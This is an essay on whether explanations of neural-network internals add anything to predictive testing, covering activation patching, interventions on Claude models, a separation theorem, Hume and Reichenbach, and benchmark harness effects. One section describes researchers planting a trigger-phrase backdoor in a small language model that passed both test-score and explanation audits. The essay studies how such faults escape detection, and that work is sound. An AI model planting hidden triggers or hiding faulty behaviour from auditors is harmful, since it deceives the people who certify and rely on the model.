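An activation is a number that a network computes from its input, unlike the settings fixed during training. Researchers often test an explanation of how a network works by copying an activation from one run into another.

A network small enough to follow by hand might receive three grades read from a chest scan, for damage to the left lung, the right lung and the heart, and return their total as a risk score. It could add the two lung grades first and then the heart grade, or it could add the right lung and heart grades first and then the left lung grade. Both methods give the same score for every scan, so comparing scores with outcomes could not show which one the network uses.

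A researcher suspects that one activation, h, holds the total for the two lungs. She tests this in four steps.

1. She runs the network on a patient with grades 5, 3 and 1. The score is 9, and she records the value of h.
2. She runs it on a second patient, with grades 1, 2 and 4. The score is 7.
3. She runs the second patient again, but overwrites h with the value from the first patient and lets the remaining steps proceed as usual.
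4. She compares the new score with the one her account implies. If h holds the lung total, its value for the first patient was 8, so the new score should be 8 + 4 = 12.

| What h holds | Value copied from the first patient | Second patient's score after the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left lung + right lung | 8 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Right lung + heart | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Something no later step uses | Any | 7 |

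A single result of 12 could be a coincidence, so she would repeat the test on many pairs of patients and copy other activations for comparison.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier work by Harding, make this kind of copying one of three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, and removing that information must make the network do worse at its task. Copying the activation from a case that has the property into another case must also make the network more likely to treat the second case as having it. They call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values match the network's at each stage. Both orders of addition are behaviourally faithful to the small network, but only one is explanatorily faithful.

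The difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to modify the network, but not to a doctor who only reads the scores, because it doesn't change the score for any scan she could submit. An explanation is useful to her only if it bears on inputs that nobody has tested.

### An explanation of a large language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) intervened on several of Anthropic's Claude models. These models process a text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word. The researchers looked for the directions in this list that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change to the list at each layer would affect the final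 layer, and averaged the results over a thousand texts to cancel out the peculiarities of any one text.

They then used these directions to read and replace intermediate steps. Sonnet 4.5 completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers. The intervention swaps the strengths of two directions and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. If the strengths are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 5. After this swap, the model's top answer was 6.

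On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues replaced that step with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested whether the direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6", an ant's number of legs. If so, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the answers directly. It took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

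In another control, the researchers built representations of the intermediate steps without using the word directions, by averaging the model's activations over texts that implied the same step. Only about 10–15% of the variance in these representations lay along the word directions. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest did so on 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values. The word directions therefore seem to account for most of the effect.

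The account is incomplete, however. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if different later steps all use the same value. But in 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the predicted answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly active before the swap. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

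Some of the most informative results were cases where an intervention had no effect. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model's internal representations as it processed questions about a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model's normal outputs were all consistent with a Spanish passage, so someone who saw only those would have had no reason to think that they depended on different internals. In a companion post, Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using these representations still interacted normally but lost its higher-order functions.

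Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the experts whom the researchers invited to comment, replicated some of the findings on a model whose settings are public (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). But even a complete account of the network might not explain the product that people use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a product may run a network repeatedly, combine several networks or call other programs, which may make its behaviour hard to explain from one network alone.

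### Reach beyond the tested cases

Astronomers can predict that the Sun will one day stop rising, even though it has risen every day so far, because they have a theory of how stars work. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, uses this example to argue that a good explanation lets us predict cases unlike any yet seen. On this view, neural networks are regularities fitted to data, so their predictions hold only for cases like that data.

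The argument draws on Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and on the physicist David Deutsch, who added that a good explanation is hard to vary. A Greek myth attributes the seasons to a marriage contract between Hades and the goddess Persephone, but another god or another contract would explain them just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to vary, because a different tilt would produce different seasons at each latitude. A curve fitted to data has the same weakness as the myth if many other curves would fit equally well.

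Habaraduwa uses the asteroid Ceres to contrast fitting data with explaining it, but the example separates the two less sharply than the argument requires. Giuseppe Piazzi observed Ceres 22 times in 1801 before it disappeared in the Sun's glare, and Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear by fitting an orbit with six adjustable numbers. Habaraduwa regards this as a prediction without an explanation, and Kepler's laws of planetary motion as an explanation. But Gauss derived his equation from Kepler's laws, as Habaraduwa mentions, so the fit succeeded because a theory had limited the possible curves. Kepler had found his laws by fitting orbits to Tycho Brahe's observations, and they describe how planets move without giving the cause, which Newton supplied later.

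The argument also concerns explanations of the world, whereas engineers who study a network's internals are explaining the network. In the table of four cases in the first section, rules A and B both fit the three labels that the learner had seen but differed on the fourth. An engineer who finds that a network computes rule A can predict that it will answer 1 in the fourth case, which she could not have learned from its score on the other three. But whether 1 is the right answer depends on the world, so to judge the network's accuracy on new cases, she also needs knowledge of the subject. For example, a radiologist who learned that the hospital's network measures the width of the heart could use what she knows about hearts to anticipate where it will go wrong.

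Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the two kinds of explanation are more closely connected. They argue that a network that does well on new cases must have learned some of the structure of the world, so its internals contain an implicit explanation that researchers can extract. They accept that some networks memorise answers or combine faulty rules of thumb, and they only conjecture that people can understand what networks learn.

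### Acting on a single prediction

Doctors act on predictions one at a time. Suppose the network gives a 0.9 probability of surgery for a patient who feels well and whose other tests are normal. Her doctor asks the engineers why, and they reply that the network is right 98% of the time. This is relevant, but they would give the same answer about every patient, so it does not help the doctor decide whether this prediction is one of the errors, or how to weigh it against what the doctor knows about the patient.

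Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an unexplained network to an oracle, which people can believe only for extrinsic reasons, such as its past success. The doctor would do better with information about the prediction itself. Suppose the engineers erase a small shadow from the scan and the probability falls to 0.1, while erasing other details barely changes it. If the doctor recognises the shadow as a fold of skin, she has good reason to set the prediction aside. If it is a lesion she had already taken into account, she should avoid counting it twice. If she had overlooked the lesion, the prediction should change her mind. She cannot learn which of these situations she is in from a success rate, even one based on similar patients.

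This is a strong argument for finding out what a prediction depended on, but a weaker one for studying internals. The engineers could edit the scan and rerun the network without examining its internals. They would need the internals to identify a step that does not appear in the input. For instance, a tester could edit the sentence about webs and establish that the answer depends on the words "spins webs", but not that the model reaches the answer by way of "spider".

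The doctor has learned about the prediction, not about the disease. Suppose the network also received the patient's heart rate, and lowering that number changed the prediction. A drug that slowed the heart might still not spare the patient an operation, because the fast heartbeat may be only a sign of the disease.

### The separation theorem

More test cases from the same population would not always help a defender of predictive validation answer these two arguments, as Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Their separation theorem states that, for any accuracy gap below 50 percentage points, there are two models that get the same scores in the test population but differ in accuracy by at least that gap in the different population where they are used. This holds for every score computed from the test cases' inputs,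 outcomes and predictions, including accuracy, calibration, the Brier score and the coverage of conformal prediction.

The proof needs only one feature that is absent from every test case. Let x be 1 if a scan shows a lesion and 0 otherwise, and let v be 1 if it shows a pacemaker and 0 otherwise. Network A computes the score 2x − 1, and network B computes 2x − 1 + 8v. Each predicts surgery if its score is above zero. Suppose patients need surgery exactly when they have a lesion.

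| Lesion (x) | Pacemaker (v) | Needs surgery | A's score and prediction | B's score and prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | No | −1, no | −1, no |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1, yes | 1, yes |
| 0 | 1 | No | −1, no | 7, yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1, yes | 9, yes |

No test patient has a pacemaker, so only the first two rows occur in the test and the term 8v is always zero. A and B therefore score each patient identically, and any statistic the hospital computes from these scores is the same for both networks, however many patients it tests. Suppose the hospital then opens a heart clinic where 80% of patients have pacemakers and half of those have lesions. B wrongly predicts surgery for the 40% of patients who have a pacemaker but no lesion, so it is right about only 60% of patients, while A is right about all of them. If half the patients with pacemakers still have lesions, the gap in accuracy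 approaches 50 percentage points as the share with pacemakers approaches 100%.

The networks do differ in their sensitivities, the amounts by which the score changes per unit of each feature. These are 2 and 0 for A, and 2 and 8 for B. Shakhovska and colleagues compare such profiles by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical profiles and about 0.24 here. A large enough weight on v would bring the cosine arbitrarily close to 0. They treat this comparison as a test of the model's explanation and require a model to pass it in addition to the usual tests of its predictions.

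They also conclude that if an alarm that uses only test results goes off 5% of the time for a sound network like A, it goes off 5% of the time for B too, because it receives the same data. In a numerical check with a weight of 8 on the idle feature, their two models matched on every test score but were 82% and 41% accurate in use. A second theorem covers nearly idle features, for which the test scores differ slightly, and shows that this difference shrinks to zero as the feature gets closer to being completely idle.

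### What the theorem divides

Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is an existence proof, and they do not claim that models in use typically contain such an idle feature. But someone can plant one deliberately, as the researchers did in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model they had trained to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most. They inserted a rare phrase into some of the training messages from one class. On test messages without the phrase, the coverage of the model's conformal predictions stayed between 88% and 90%. When they added the phrase to messages from the other class, the model misclassified almost all of them, compared with 39% for a model trained without the phrase.

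This supports their claim about test scores but not their remedy. Their explanation audit also missed the phrase, because it measured which words the model relied on in the same kind of clean messages, none of which contained the phrase. B's weight on pacemakers is visible from any scan only because B's score is a simple sum. In a large network, a step may have no measurable effect until its trigger appears, so an engineer who studies the internals only on test cases may learn no more about that step than a statistician would. A similar attack on a simpler text classifier did raise the audit's measure of change, from 0.10 to 0.18, but this was still below the limit of 0.20 that Shakhovska and colleagues use for accepting a model.

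A tester can also tell A from B without examining the inside of either network. She needs only one invented scan with a pacemaker and no lesion, for which A predicts no surgery and B predicts surgery. She can also measure the sensitivities this way, by raising v from 0 to 0.1, which raises B's score by 0.8 and leaves A's unchanged. The theorem does not cover such queries, because it restricts the tester to cases from the test population. Dwork and colleagues recommended that auditors have this kind of access.

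Shakhovska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that detecting the fault requires access to the model's decision mechanism, and that, under the theorem's constraints, buyers who can reach a model only through a vendor's interface cannot certify it against such faults. But those constraints don't apply to a buyer who can submit any input she likes. The theorem limits what a tester can learn from sampled cases, and does not show that she must inspect the network's mechanism rather than query it with inputs she chooses.

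In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) regard that separation as "at best, misleading" in general. They accept that many algorithms can compute the same function, as the two orders of addition do. But researchers usually find out what an internal part does by changing it and observing the output, and well-chosen edge cases can also give evidence of which algorithm a network uses.

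Queries are seriously limited because the tester has to think to ask about pacemakers. Suppose B's extra term took effect only when sixty yes-or-no features formed one particular pattern. Trying all 2^60 patterns at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. An engineer who found the step inside the network might be able to read the pattern directly, if her reading of the internals was reliable. The theorem is therefore best used to argue that a tester can learn where to look by examining the internals.

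Finding the step would not show that it is a fault. If every patient with a pacemaker needed surgery, B would be right about all of them and A would be wrong about those without a lesion, though the sensitivities would be the same as before. A comparison with a reference model shows that two networks differ, but the hospital needs medical knowledge or further outcomes to decide which to prefer.

The idle feature resembles Goodman's "grue", since every test scan fits both A and B. Huegerich's rule gives an idle step no credit, so the hospital's record would support A even if the hospital had tested B. That verdict is enough for emeralds, because someone who prefers "green" can go on predicting green. But a hospital that has installed B will keep using it until an engineer finds the idle step and sets its weight to zero. The record would still apply to the altered network, because it would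 give the same answers on all 10,000 test scans.

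## Whether a causal explanation escapes the problem of induction

An engineer who finds the pacemaker step in network B and sets its weight to zero relies on her account of what that step does. Habaraduwa compares a theory of stars with a list of past sunrises, which suggests that such an account is a different kind of knowledge from a record of successes. Hume would have disagreed, because he held that people learn about causes only by experiencing which events follow which.

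### What an intervention teaches

Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another for the first time sees contact and then movement, but no power that forces the second ball to move. After many similar collisions, she expects the movement as soon as she sees the contact. As Wu (2026) explains in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Hume thought our idea that causes necessitate their effects comes from this felt habit of passing from one event to the next. The habit grows stronger with uniform experience and weaker with conflicting experience.

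Interventions also rely on induction, even though the researcher makes the change herself. If she overwrites the activation h and sees a patient's score change from 7 to 12, she has seen one event follow another, and she is generalising if she concludes that h holds the lung total for every patient. Hume rejected a similar idea, that we learn what power is by willing our limbs to move. Wu points out that some modern theories of causal learning start from things Hume rejected, such as a sense of agency, so the origin of the idea of a cause is still in dispute, but this dispute does not affect what the evidence from an intervention supports.

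Hume accepted that one careful experiment can reveal a cause, because long experience has already taught us to expect like effects from like causes. Researchers who work on a frozen network can reason the same way, since they know from experience that computers repeat their arithmetic. From one run, they can learn what a given change does to a given scan, but not what it does to other scans.

Some claims about networks can escape Hume's argument, unlike claims about bread, because a network's settings define a mathematical function and Hume held that thought alone can establish mathematical truths. Network B's score is 2x − 1 + 8v, so it follows by algebra that a pacemaker adds 8 to the score of every possible scan, including scans nobody has made. The engineer needs experience only to know that the file contains these settings and that the computer will follow them. If researchers could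 prove equally short statements about large networks, their accounts of those networks would largely escape the problem of induction, although their beliefs about patients would not.

Researchers usually write a simplified account of a large network and check it on a sample of interventions, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude models. Such an account is an inductive claim with an error rate. If it correctly predicted the results of 300 randomly chosen interventions, it could still be wrong about up to 1% of interventions of the same kind, at 95% confidence. That calculation depends on the same assumption about new cases as the hospital's test.

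### More varied evidence

The best reply for a defender of causal explanation is to accept all this and argue that a causal account, though inductive, draws on more, and more varied, evidence than the output record. The hospital's record contains 10,000 predictions and their outcomes. An engineer who studies the network's internals can add the values at each step, the effects of changing them, and what other engineers have learned about similar networks. A false account may fit one of these kinds of evidence by luck, but it is much less likely to fit them all.

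Reichenbach's view that inductions can correct one another supports this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his method of cross-induction with ten series of measurements of the gravitational constant, from the Earth, the Moon, seven other planets and a laboratory balance. If every series except Mercury's gives a value close to g, the posit that the true value is close to g gets a weight of 9/10. When the posit rested on one series it was blind, meaning that its weight was unknown, and the other series provide the evidence for assigning one.

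Engineers could assess explanations of networks in the same way. Suppose they have explained 20 networks and used each explanation to predict how the network would handle a new kind of scan. If 18 of these predictions were right, a similar prediction about the 21st network has a weight of 0.9 before anyone tests it. This assumes that the 20 networks are a suitable reference class for the next one. Creary also objected in 1969 that Reichenbach's premises do not support his claim that combined inductions find limits sooner.

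Evidence about a system's internals can also be less varied than it looks. All of it may come from the same kind of case, as it did in the audit that missed the planted phrase.

### The cubical world

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach imagined people who live inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. Birds outside cast shadows on the ceiling, and mirrors cast a second set of shadows on one of the walls. The people can see the shadows but never the birds. In the story, as retold in Neuber's *Reichenbach* (2021), they at first believe that nothing exists outside the cube. Then a physicist, whom Reichenbach calls Copernicus, looks through a telescope and notices that the dark dots are shaped like animals and that each dot on the ceiling matches one on the wall. He concludes that this cannot be chance and that each pair of shadows has a single cause outside.

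*Reichenbach's cubical universe and the problem of the external world* (Sober 2011) begins the argument with likelihoods. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Suppose each shadow flaps its wings in one second out of ten, and consider 20 seconds in which the ceiling shadow flaps. If the two shadows have no causal connection, the probability that the wall shadow flaps in all 20 is 0.1^20. If one bird causes both shadows, the probability is close to 1.

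This calculation favours the bird over coincidence, but it does not establish how probable the bird is, which also depends on how probable it was before anyone compared the shadows. Sober finds that Reichenbach goes on to use such prior probabilities. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected in 1938 that Reichenbach could not have them. If probabilities are frequencies, we would have to know how often worlds like this one contain hidden causes, and universes are "not so plentiful as blackberries". The objection is much weaker for networks, because engineers have many of them and can build small ones whose internals they know in advance.

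The positivists in Reichenbach's story reply to Copernicus that talk of birds is only another way of talking about pairs of shadows. Reichenbach answered that the bird hypothesis has surplus meaning, because it implies predictions that go beyond any list of shadows already seen. If a storm knocked one of the mirrors out of place, for example, someone who knew only that the shadows had always matched would expect them to keep matching. But anyone who had also worked out how light reaches the wall would expect the wall shadows to be disrupted while the ceiling shadows continued as before.

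Reichenbach therefore supports those who explain internals, but only up to a point. He thought we could legitimately infer hidden causes from correlations between their effects, as physicists did when they inferred the existence of atoms. He compared the later experiments that recorded the tracks of single particles to breaking through the walls of the cube. Sober argues that the idea of intervention can strengthen the inference to hidden causes, which would help engineers, who can intervene at will.

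But the inference to the birds is itself an induction, so it gives their existence a weight, not certainty. Reichenbach also thought we are free to aim for either causal explanation or mere description, though the choice has lasting consequences. Neuber concludes that he wavered between realism about hidden causes and a more pragmatic view. He could consistently encourage engineers to study a network's internals to predict its behavior better, without telling the doctors to ignore a 98% record because nobody can explain it.

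### Several explanations of one network

Engineers have an advantage over the people in the cube because they can read every activation directly. But there are too many activations to follow, so engineers have to choose how to summarise them, and different summaries can fit the same network.

A small network might store the left lung's grade in activation a and the right lung's grade in activation b, then return a score equal to a + b plus the heart grade. One researcher might report that the network represents each lung separately. Another might report that it represents the total damage to the lungs, a + b, and the difference between them, a − b, and that the difference doesn't affect the score. Either pair of numbers can be worked out from the other, so both accounts make the same prediction for every possible intervention, and no experiment on the network could favour one over the other.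 For example, both predict that raising a by 1 will raise the score by 1.

Researchers meet a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a network's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The number of features found depends on the experimenter's choices, and many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single true set. They would judge a description of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one.

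This is a good answer when the descriptions make the same predictions, as the two accounts of the lungs do. It does not help when two accounts predict the same results for every experiment so far but different results for one that nobody has performed. "The network responds to lesions" and "the network responds to lesions and pacemakers" both fit any number of interventions on scans without pacemakers. At most one of them is true of network B, and inferring which one from those interventions raises the problem of induction again, this time about the network's internal workings.

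Explanation methods also disagree with one another. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that an explanation deserves trust if different methods produce it in comparable contexts. Their proposal extends the robustness analysis that Durán and Formanek recommend for simulations to explanations, and follows the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". But Schuster and Boge accept that all the methods may agree and still be wrong, and that there is usually no known correct explanation to check them against. They therefore also require each method to be consistent across related cases, though neither requirement rules out a mistake that all the methods share.

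A more direct test is to make predictions from the explanation itself, as Selbæk and Hammer do in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026). A partial dependence curve, a common kind of explanation, gives the model's average prediction when one feature is set to each value in turn and the others keep their values from the data. Selbæk and Hammer add up the curves for all the features, adjust the overall level, and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on unseen cases.

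The two rules from the first section show what this test can reveal. Rule A answers 1 if at least one input is 1, and rule B answers 1 if exactly one is. Suppose all four combinations of inputs are equally common. Under rule A, the average answer is 0.5 when the first input is 0 and 1 when the first input is 1, and the same holds for the second input. Under rule B, the average is 0.5 for each value of either input.

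| First input | Second input | Rule A | Rebuilt from A's curves | Rule B | Rebuilt from B's curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

The curves account for two thirds of the variance in rule A's answers and none of the variance in rule B's. B's curves are correct as averages, but they don't show that its inputs matter only in combination.

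Selbæk and Hammer proved that summed partial dependence curves are the best possible summary of this additive kind when the features are independent, but not when they are dependent. They compared four methods on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. A rival method, SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, did slightly worse than the curves when features were independent and did best on real data with dependent features. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged some explanations on purpose to test whether established quality measures would detect the damage. One measure failed to detect a shuffled explanation, and those that reward simplicity gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones.

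These results concern methods that summarise how a model's predictions vary with its inputs, so they bear only indirectly on mechanistic interpretability. The unseen cases also came from the same datasets as the other cases, so a high score would not rule out an idle step like the one in network B. But researchers could use new kinds of input to test an account of a network's internals in the same way.

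### From the network to the world

Suppose the people in the cube train a network to predict the wall shadows from the ceiling shadows. The network could be right every time by copying the ceiling pattern. A researcher who studied its internals could find the copying step and describe the network correctly. But her account would leave out the birds that cast both sets of shadows, and anyone who took it as an explanation of the shadows would wrongly conclude that the ceiling shadows cause the wall shadows.

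Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this gap remains even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly. Researchers establish a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model works as the phenomenon does, and a more detailed account of the network's circuits only adds information about the network. Researchers need other evidence, such as an independent theory or interventions on the phenomenon.

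This counts against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a successful network must have learned some of the structure of the world, which researchers can extract. It is compatible with a more modest hope of Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that interpretability can help people understand the patterns models find in DNA and protein data. Oh and Jin accept that a model can supply hypotheses if scientists check them against other evidence.

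They also agree with reliabilists that a model that tracks outcomes well is good enough for prediction, so their argument does not weaken the hospital's case for using its network. A faithful account can still help someone anticipate errors. For example, a person in the cube who knew about both the mirrors and the copying step could foresee that the network would fail as soon as a mirror moved.

### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

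Explanations of neural networks' internals have a track record, and critics consider it poor. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott list promising results that later tests undermined. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision, but one method produced almost the same maps after researchers had set layers of the network to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

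The BERT result is a failure of induction, because the explanation fitted one sample of sentences but not the next, just as a network can do well on one hospital's scans and badly on another's. The saliency maps failed when researchers intervened on the network, which shows that interventions can expose a bad explanation even when people find it convincing.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the aim itself is mistaken. A large model's parameters take up terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. A summary that short must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to summarise a whole network, because the summary would omit rarely used steps. It is less serious for an engineer with a narrower question, such as what the network does when a scan shows a pacemaker.

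Critics of mechanistic interpretability compare it to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the air. Williams and colleagues reply that this charge of reductionism does not apply, because philosophers of science recognise mechanisms at many levels and do not treat the lowest as the most real. Their reply answers the comparison with molecules but does not address the evidence about failed explanations.

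That evidence has also become less one-sided since May 2025, when Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns as "roughly nonexistent". The later experiments on Claude models succeeded in most trials with the 50 questions, although they failed in at least 30%. The critics do not recommend relying on outputs alone, but favour representation engineering, in which researchers identify patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. This also involves studying and changing a network's internals, so the critics disagree with mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly about the level at which to do it.

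### A theory that only has to fit

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) take a middle position based on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. Van Fraassen held that a scientific theory must be empirically adequate, meaning it fits the observable phenomena, but need not be true about things nobody can observe. In his view, someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits to working with it.

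Müller and colleagues apply this to a network whose settings are fixed. Their theory of the network is a simpler model, such as a set of readable rules, that must give the same answer as the network in every case observed so far. A single disagreement makes the theory inadequate, and the people maintaining it must then revise it and document the change. Müller and colleagues make no claim about how the network reaches its answers.

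At the hospital, the theory of network B might begin as "predict surgery if there is a lesion". This rule matches B on every test scan. When someone submits a scan with a pacemaker and no lesion, B predicts surgery but the rule does not, so the engineers revise the rule to "predict surgery if there is a lesion or a pacemaker". The revised rule is easy to read, and a doctor can challenge it. But the original rule was just as adequate until it failed, and the method gave the engineers no way to foresee the failure.

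Müller and colleagues require agreement only with the available observations and give no guarantee about others. Van Fraassen's standard covers all observable phenomena, so anyone who believes that a theory meets it is already making an inductive claim. His caution about unobservable things also matters less here, because engineers can read every number in a network. Müller and colleagues even count measurements taken from inside the network as observations. An empiricist could therefore accept the results of activation copying and object only to calling them the network's true reasoning. She and someone who does call them that would both still have to predict how the network will respond to untested inputs.

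### Predicting failures in advance

If an explanation is an inductive claim supported by more evidence, its users should be able to foresee failures that people who have only a record of the system's outputs miss. One test could use 100 networks that have passed a held-out test. One team would get each network's predictions and the actual outcomes, and could submit any inputs it liked. A second team would have the same access and time, but could also study and change the networks' internals. Before anyone ran the networks on new kinds of cases, each team would state the probability that each network's error rate would at least double.

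Suppose 20 of the 100 networks then fail in this way. If the first team could not tell the networks apart and gave each a 0.2 probability of failure, its Brier score would be 0.16. If the second team gave 0.6 to 25 networks, of which 15 failed, and about 0.07 to the other 75, of which 5 failed, its score would be about 0.107. The improvement would come from resolution.

The failures would have to arise naturally, because engineers who know that someone has planted a fault know there is something to find. The teams would also have to commit to their predictions beforehand, since explaining a failure is much easier than foreseeing one. If the second team kept doing better than the first on new networks, a hospital would have the same kind of reason to pay for an explanation as it has to use the network. If the second team did no better, the hospital would learn more about future errors by spending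 the money on more test cases.

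## Whether the tested cases represent the cases of use

More test cases help the hospital foresee its network's errors only if those cases resemble the patients it will treat. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. Both sides of the dispute accept that such shifts are common, but they disagree about whether better-chosen tests can deal with them or whether an account of the system's internals is needed.

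A test score is an average over a population, so it can change when the mix of patients does, as the coverage of a conformal range can. Suppose a second hospital buys the network, and 30% of its patients have metal implants. If the network is still wrong about 10% of patients with implants and 1.7% of the rest, its overall error rate will be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1.7%, or about 4.2%, instead of 2%. The second hospital can calculate this rate in advance because the test covered both groups.

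A larger test cannot reduce the uncertainty about a group that was missing from it. If 5% of a second hospital's patients are from a group the test left out, and the network is wrong about 2% of the rest, its overall error rate there could be anything from 1.9% to 6.9%. Testing another million of the first hospital's patients would not narrow this range, because the error rate for the missing group would still be unknown.

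### The same system under two set-ups

A score also depends on how the testers run the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a player has to discover by playing. Software called a harness passes each game to the AI model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results of two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

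| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the harness alone changes the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at the high one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the Standard harness, but a reader would have credited the whole gap to the new model.

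OpenAI had already found that the test's set-up affected the score of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI employees describe reading the model's attempts at the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh on every turn. When the employees kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They found the cause in the test's software and logs, without studying the model's internals.

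ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT, so that score is probably the better guide for someone who will use the model there. Neither score is much of a guide to performance on work that looks nothing like the games. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

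### Weather forecasts and protein structures

Weather forecasting is close to the ideal case for predictive validation. A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for how the air will move. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict what comes next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds, and *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (ECMWF, 2026) describes the centre's first operational machine-learned forecasts as a major development. ECMWF also publishes scorecards comparing the current versions of the two systems, so anyone can see where one performs worse than the other. It upgraded both in May 2026, and AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* reports that the learned system's new wave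 forecasts were substantially better than the physical model's in the medium range.

The most detailed figures come from *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), which compared forecasts of air temperature for every day of 2022 at 351,848 points on land. Each system produced an ensemble, a set of 50 or more forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The researchers scored the ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from a single yes-or-no event to a range of temperatures. It is the squared error in the forecast probability that the temperature stays below a given value, added up over all possible values.

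In three-day forecasts, Google's WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble by 25%, and a second learned model, WeatherGen, improved on it by 17%. Applying a simple statistical correction, fitted to past errors, improved the physics-based forecasts by 14%. Much of the learned models' advantage over the uncorrected forecasts may therefore come from removing regular biases, which a forecaster can do without a neural network.

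The learned systems also depend on physics. ECMWF starts its learned ensemble from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. The test scores therefore measure the learned model combined with that estimate, and would not carry over to a weather service that switched off its physics-based system.

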